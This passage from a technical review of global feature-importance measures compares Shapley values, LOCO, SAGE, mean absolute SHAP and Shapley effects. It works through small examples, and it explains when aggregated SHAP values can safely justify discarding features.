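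| All except $x_1$ | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| All except $x_1$ | All identical | 0 | 8.1 |

In the last row, the nine other features together produce a variance of $9^2 = 81$, which must be divided equally among ten identical features. Verdinelli and Wasserman's printed formula would give one feature 100, which cannot be right because it exceeds the total. Their point still holds after the correction, since $x_1$ gets a large Shapley value without any direct effect on the outcome. LOCO has the opposite weakness in the second row, where it gives zero to the only feature that matters.

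Their remedy is to divide LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For a linear outcome, this gives the squared coefficient $\beta_j^2$ regardless of how the features are correlated. The exception is a feature that is an exact function of the others, for which LOCO and the divisor are both zero. For nonlinear outcomes, correlation can still distort the result. The squared coefficient also depends on units, so measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its score by a million. Ranking features this way therefore requires a common scale, which SAGE does not need.

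Another version, decorrelated LOCO, calculates the score that a feature would have if it were independent of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain", because it requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur in the data. In one simulation, the outcome was $5x_1$ plus noise, and a second feature was three times the square of $x_1$ plus noise. Most pairs of values for the two features were therefore nearly impossible, and the decorrelated score was far too low.

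In most of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, ordinary LOCO divided by the unpredictable variance did better than the Shapley value. They judged the measures by how free they were from the effects of correlation, a standard that suits a measure designed to recover a coefficient. LOCO can also be hard to estimate. With standard random forests, the estimate fell further below the true value as the correlation among the features rose, so they had to fit a linear regression first and use the forest only for the residuals.

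"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" recommends the adjusted LOCO for general use and advises against Shapley values except in special cases. One such case is a computer experiment in which the user controls the distribution of the features and can make them independent. An unused feature then gets a Shapley effect of zero, and only the variance from real interactions is split between features.

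## When averages of single-prediction values measure global importance

Explaining many predictions produces a table of contributions, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. Reducing each column to one number gives a candidate score for that feature's global importance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that most global scores are averages over individual cases. SAGE, for example, averages shares of the loss, which requires the correct outcomes, while the usual SHAP ranking averages shares of the prediction and needs only the model and its inputs.

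### Averaging with and without the sign

For any model, the plain average of a feature's contributions over the whole reference population is zero. In the marginal game, each contribution is a mean of comparisons between the instance $x$ and a single reference input $r$. Swapping $x$ and $r$ reverses the sign of every contribution, so the comparisons cancel in pairs if every member of the population serves as both an instance and a reference. In the conditional game, the average is zero because the expected output given any set of known features averages to the null prediction. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) calls such zeros "uninteresting".

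A signed average over part of the population can be informative. By additivity, a group's average contributions add up to the difference between its average prediction and the null prediction. In the linear model $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the instances with a positive $x_1$ have average contributions of 1 from $x_1$ and 0 from $x_2$. Their average prediction is 5, compared with a null prediction of 4, so $x_1$ accounts for the whole difference.

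To get a score for the whole population, SHAP users compute the mean absolute SHAP value, $E\big[|\phi_i(X)|\big]$. For the linear model this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. These scores add up to 2.5, but the predictions are on average only 1.72 away from the null prediction, because opposite contributions to the same prediction no longer cancel once their signs are dropped. The scores are therefore not shares of any total.

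The axioms that hold for each prediction don't carry over to these averages. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a clinical paper, describes SHAP as "globally consistent" and takes this to mean that explanations can be aggregated across predictions. But consistency only guarantees that a feature's contribution won't fall when its increments rise, and a rise from −1 to 0 lowers the mean absolute value.

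### Plotting the average for each feature value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the signs in their 2014 model plots, which show the average contribution of each value of a feature. For independent features, they proved that the average contribution of the value $q$ is

$$\psi_i(q) = E\big[f(X_1, \dots, q, \dots, X_n)\big] - \phi_0,$$

where $q$ replaces the value of feature $i$. The proof starts from the mixed inputs, which take some values from the instance and the rest from a reference input. When the features are independent, a mixture of two random inputs has the same distribution as one random input. Every ordering therefore gives the same average, namely the effect of setting feature $i$ to $q$ in a random input. This is the partial dependence of the output on the feature, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed plotting in 2001, shifted so that its average is zero.

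One of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's artificial data sets uses the earlier rule with thresholds for $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, but adds two irrelevant features instead of copies. For a model that follows the rule, with uniform features, the curve for $A_1$ is −0.21 when $A_1$ is below its threshold of 0.5 and +0.21 when it is above. Their plots showed similar steps for a decision tree and smoother curves for a neural network. The plots also showed that the irrelevant features had small effects on the network's output, which meant that it had overfitted slightly.

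For an additive model, the curves give the exact contribution of every value, so a reader can add them up to obtain any prediction. When features interact, the curves can be flat even though the features completely determine the output. Suppose $f = x_1x_2$ and each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Every contribution is then $1/2$ or $-1/2$, but $\psi_1(1) = 0$ because $E[X_2] = 0$. The other averages are also zero, so both curves are flat.

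Štrumbelj and Kononenko also drew a grey line to show importance. It gives the standard deviation of the differences that $\psi_i(q)$ averages, where each difference is $f$ with the value $q$ minus $f$ with the original value. For $x_1 = 1$ in the product, these differences are 0, 2 or −2, with a standard deviation of 1.41. A flat curve with a high grey line is therefore a sign of an interaction. They describe the line as the standard deviation of the feature's contributions, but this is true only for additive models. In the product, the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5.

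*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) describes a marginal contribution, in general, as the sum of the feature's main effect, which the partial dependence plot shows, and an equal share of each interaction that involves the feature. These parts can cancel within a single prediction, and taking the absolute value afterwards does not recover them.

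For example, let $f = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, again with independent random signs. The contribution of $x_1$ is $x_1 + x_1x_2$, which is 2 or −2 when $x_2 = 1$ and zero when $x_2 = -1$. The contribution of $x_2$ is $x_1x_2$. Both features have a mean absolute value of 1, even though $x_1$ also has a main effect. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part of a contribution before adding the parts, which gives 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

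### The case for starting from single predictions

Lundberg and colleagues argued for building global summaries from local values in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), the journal version of their work on TreeSHAP. A single global score mixes how often a feature matters with how much it matters when it does. A plot of the feature's contributions to all the predictions shows the two separately, and TreeSHAP is fast enough to compute those contributions for a whole data set.

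They tried this on three medical problems. In a model of mortality in the United States, they found risk factors with large effects on a small number of people. They also found groups of people with similar risk profiles, and interactions among the risk factors for kidney disease. For a model in use at a hospital, they explained its errors instead of its predictions, to see which features were making it less accurate over time. This divides the loss on each case among the features, and SAGE averages those same shares.

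These results are a good argument for looking at the whole set of contributions. They give much less support to the mean absolute value, which mixes frequency and size again. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, a paper with Lundberg among its authors, call rankings by mean absolute value "makeshift". They compared this ranking with three others:

- the range, from a feature's lowest contribution to its highest
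- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of instances in which the feature's contribution is among the three largest

In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute Shapley value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, and working hours for 34%.

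Okeson and colleagues then showed all four rankings to seven developers who had first seen only the usual one. Five looked for features whose positions differed between the rankings, either to learn about the model or to start debugging it. One noticed a group of patients with recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausibly low. The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model. The researchers counted this as a success because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. Several doubted that they would have time for four rankings at work. The study shows how developers can use the rankings, but with seven participants and a fixed order of presentation, it doesn't establish how much the rankings help.

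### One model, three rankings

Global measures can disagree even without interactions or correlations. Suppose the model is $f = x_1 + x_2$ with independent features, where $x_1$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is 10 with probability 0.02 and otherwise 0. If the true outcome is $Y = x_1$, the model has learned the effect of $x_1$ correctly but also adds $x_2$, which is unrelated to the outcome.

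The mean of $x_2$ is 0.2, so the null prediction is 0.2 and the contributions are $\phi_1 = x_1$ and $\phi_2 = x_2 - 0.2$. The mean absolute value of $\phi_1$ is 1. For $\phi_2$ it is

$$0.98 \cdot 0.2 + 0.02 \cdot 9.8 = 0.392.$$

The variance of the output is the sum of the two features' variances, which are 1 and $100 \cdot 0.02 \cdot 0.98 = 1.96$. These two variances are the Shapley effects before division by the total variance.

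SAGE with squared error needs the loss for every coalition:

| Known features | Prediction | Expected squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1 + 0.2$ | 0.04 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 3 | −1.96 |
| Both | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | −0.96 |

Learning $x_1$ reduces the error by 1 and learning $x_2$ raises it by 1.96, whichever is learned first. The SAGE values are therefore 1 and −1.96. Their sum is −0.96, so the full model's error is 0.96 higher than the error from always predicting its average output.

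| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution | 1 | 0.392 |
| Share of instances with the largest contribution | 98% | 2% |
| Typical range of contributions | 2 | 0 |
| Full range of contributions | 2 | 10 |
| Share of output variance, in squared units | 1 | 1.96 |
| SAGE value | 1 | −1.96 |

$x_1$ is more than twice as important as $x_2$ by mean absolute value, but $x_2$ is almost twice as important as $x_1$ by variance, because squaring gives more weight to rare but large contributions. $x_2$ is harmful by predictive value. All these numbers are exact and describe the same model on the same population, so better estimation would not remove the differences.

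If the true outcome were $x_1 + x_2$, the SAGE values would be 1 and 1.96 and every other row would stay the same. Contributions to predictions contain no information about the outcome, so no summary of them can show whether a feature helps or harms accuracy. This is why *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) has separate global games for sensitivity and performance, in addition to its local game.

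Rare values are also easy to miss in a small data set. In 13% of random samples of 100 rows, $x_2$ is never 10. If those rows also serve as the background data, $x_2$ appears to contribute nothing.

### Recovering the shares of the variance

Some averages of contributions measure a well-defined global quantity. Multiplying each contribution by the difference between the prediction and the null prediction, then averaging, gives the covariance between the contribution and the output. In the conditional game, this covariance equals the Shapley effect.

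The proof is short. The value of a coalition is the best guess at the output from its features, $E[f(X) \mid X_S]$. The error of a best guess is uncorrelated with the guess itself, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_S],\, f(X)\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f(X) \mid X_S]\big).$$

The right-hand side is the value function of the Shapley effects. Contributions are weighted sums of coalition values, and covariance respects sums, so the same weights give

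$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i(X), f(X)\big) = \text{Shapley effect of feature } i.$$

The result holds for the conditional game whether or not the features are independent. It holds for the marginal game only when they are independent, because the two games are then identical.

The variance of the contributions is a different quantity. For independent features, the model is a sum of uncorrelated pieces $f_W$, one for each set $W$ of features, and each contribution takes an equal share of every piece that involves the feature:

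$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{W \ni i} \frac{f_W(x_W)}{|W|}.$$

If $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance of the piece $f_W$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i, f) = \sum_{W \ni i} \frac{\sigma_W^2}{|W|}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) = \sum_{W \ni i} \frac{\sigma_W^2}{|W|^2}.$$

The two are equal if the feature takes part in no interactions. Otherwise the variance is smaller, because each interaction contributes only its own variance divided by the square of the number of features involved. In the model $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ with random signs, the main effect has a variance of 1 and the interaction 4.

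| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of contributions | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Covariance with the output | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Only the last row adds up to the output's variance of 5.

The paper on cohort refinement computes the Shapley effects another way. It squares each coalition's distance from the average prediction, divides the credit among the features, and then averages the resulting local values over the data. For $f = x_1x_2$, the squared distance is 1 when both features are known and 0 otherwise, so each feature gets $1/2$, which is its Shapley effect. Squaring the ordinary contribution of $1/2$ gives only $1/4$. Getting shares of the variance therefore requires either squaring before dividing the credit or using the covariance.

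### A feature with no contribution anywhere

People often use the mean absolute value to decide which features to ignore. A single contribution of zero is weak evidence for ignoring a feature. In the two-feature example of Létoffé and colleagues, the deciding feature contributes nothing at $(1, 1)$, but its mean absolute value over the four equally likely inputs is $1/4$. Even a contribution of zero at every data point may not show that a feature can be ignored.

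Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can affect a model's output even when its average absolute SHAP value is zero. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane, and the output on the ring clearly varies with both features. Yet the Shapley value of one feature under the marginal game is zero at every point of the ring. Because Shapley values are linear in the model's outputs, they could find such a model with a linear program. They constrained that feature's Shapley values on the ring to be zero and searched for outputs that still differed between two points with the same value of the other feature. They could also choose the outputs off the ring freely, and these affect the Shapley values because the marginal game evaluates the model there too.

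A version with four data points is small enough to check by hand. Let the data consist of $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in equal numbers, and let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

On all four points the output is simply $x_1$. To explain the prediction of 1 for $(1, 0)$, we need these coalition values:

- With nothing known, the average output is 0.
- With only $x_1 = 1$ known, $x_2$ is 0 half of the time, which gives 1, and otherwise 1 or −1, which gives −3. The average is −1.
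- With only $x_2 = 0$ known, the average is 0.
- With both known, the output is 1.

Learning $x_1$ first lowers the expected output by 1, and learning it second raises the expected output by 1, so its contribution is zero. The same calculation for all nine combinations of feature values gives the following table.

| Input | In the data | Output | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
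| $(1,0)$ | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1,0)$ | Yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | No | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ | No | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| $(0,0)$ | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean absolute Shapley values over the data are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. An analyst who trusted this ranking would discard $x_1$, which alone determines every real prediction, and keep $x_2$, which alone is no better than the null prediction.

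The conditional game gives $x_1$ full credit here. More generally, if a feature's conditional contribution is zero at every data point, that contribution's covariance with the output is zero, and so is the feature's Shapley effect. Since no increment in the game behind Shapley effects can be negative, every increment must then be zero, including the one for joining all the other features. The other features therefore determine the output on the data. The drawback is that the conditional game can make the opposite error, giving an unused copy of a feature as much credit as the original, as in Janzing and colleagues' example.

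Both counterexamples were constructed deliberately, so they do not show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But a developer who wants to hide a feature's role could train one on purpose, much as Frye and colleagues hid the role of sex in their income model.

### Shuffling each column

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose averaging over more inputs than the data contain. Their extended distribution keeps each feature's range and frequencies from the data but makes the features independent. In the small example, it covers all nine combinations. They prove that the model's output does not depend on feature $i$ anywhere in this extended set if and only if the feature's contribution is zero at every point of the set.

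The harder direction of the proof splits the contribution in two:

1. Let $A_i f$ be the weighted average of the values of all coalitions that contain feature $i$, and $B_i f$ that of all coalitions without it. The contribution is $A_i f - B_i f$.
2. If the contribution is zero everywhere, then $A_i f = B_i f$. The right-hand side never uses the value of feature $i$, so $A_i f$ does not depend on it either.
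3. The operation $A_i$ is invertible, and it turns functions that ignore feature $i$ into functions that ignore it. The original $f$ must therefore ignore the feature too.

Most of the work lies in showing that $A_i$ is invertible, for which they use the theory of Lie algebras.

In practice, averages are rarely exactly zero, but the result also has a version for small averages. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute Shapley value is at most $\varepsilon$ when both the instances and the reference inputs come from the extended distribution. Then some function of the other $n - 1$ features approximates the model with a mean squared error below $n^2\varepsilon$.

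This bound is loose. Predicting a constant already gives an error of at most $1/4$, so with 30 features the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003. The covariance result gives a tighter bound. For independent features, the Shapley effect is at least $1/n$ of the error from leaving the feature out. That effect is also at most $\varepsilon$, because no output is more than 1 away from the null prediction. So the error is at most $n\varepsilon$, which is informative for 30 features when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.008.

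Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their bound to Kernel SHAP by adding a term for the difference between its average on the sample and the value it approaches with unlimited data. They prove this directly from the regression that Kernel SHAP solves, so the estimates need not be close to the true Shapley values.

To apply the remedy, the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately, which keeps every feature's values but breaks the links between features. The analyst then runs Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute Shapley values as usual. In the small example, this raises the mean absolute Shapley value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5.

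### What shuffling does not fix

The value for $x_2$ in the same example is also 0.5 after shuffling, even though the model's real predictions do not require $x_2$. A small value after shuffling is a reason to discard a feature, but a large one is not a reason to keep it, because the model may depend on the feature only for inputs that never occur.

The bound for small values is also an average over the extended distribution, in which real inputs can be rare. Suppose ten features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal one another. After shuffling, all ten agree in only one row out of 512 on average. A model could depend on a feature only in those rows, which are the only ones that matter in practice, and this dependence would barely affect the average. The guarantee for contributions of exactly zero does not have this problem, because it covers every point.

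Shuffling does not measure accuracy either. In the example with three rankings, the features are already independent, so shuffling changes nothing, and the harmful feature keeps its value of 0.392. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who already use SHAP averages to eliminate features. They do not recommend it as a first choice, because better methods exist. Sarpong and Commey likewise treat feature selection as a separate modelling decision, which requires a game that matches the purpose of the selection.

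### How researchers use the averages

Practitioners commonly rank features by mean absolute Shapley value. All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed in 2020 used such rankings, although some knew of the measure's problems. *φ-Table* (2025) describes ranking by attribution size as the common format for global SHAP reports. Neither source measures what share of applied papers rank features this way.

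Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific papers that do, published between 2022 and 2024. One picks the top 20 of 48 variables in a model of physiological age, and another picks the top four of 32 in a study of wastewater treatment. A study of alcohol misuse treats brain features as significant if their mean absolute value is at least twice the average. Most of the ten focus on the top-ranked features, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that scientists were careful about discarding features. The counterexample still matters for such papers, because a feature with an average of zero never reaches the top of the list.

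The ranking is a reasonable way to choose features for closer study if the features are roughly independent and the question is how far each one typically moves this model's predictions. The averages are in the units of the model's output, which makes them easier to read than shares of the variance. The ranking is misleading when a paper presents it as a list of what drives the outcome itself.

A global ranking can also be a poor guide to individual cases. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared local and global SHAP rankings of features extracted from a language model's internal activity. Only some of these features are active in any one sentence. For 100 sentences, the paper switched features off and measured the effects. The table gives the average rank correlation between each ranking and the size of the effects.

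| Model and features compared | Local ranking | Global ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network, active features only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The local ranking did better mainly because it showed which features were active. Among the active features, the global ranking did about as well as the local one for the linear model and clearly better for the neural network. Local values were still better at predicting the direction of the effects.

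In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) derive local explanations from global importance, reversing the usual procedure. They object that increments can cancel for a single prediction, which cannot happen with Shapley effects. They also object that local contributions are not really local, because a feature can receive one even if the model uses it only for other cases, as happens with the third feature in Huang and Marques-Silva's example.

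R-LOCO measures how much worse a model's prediction for each case becomes without a given feature. It then groups cases with similar results and gives every case its group's average importance. This removes the influence of distant cases that work differently, but R-LOCO still shares LOCO's weakness of giving zero importance to features that are exact copies of each other.
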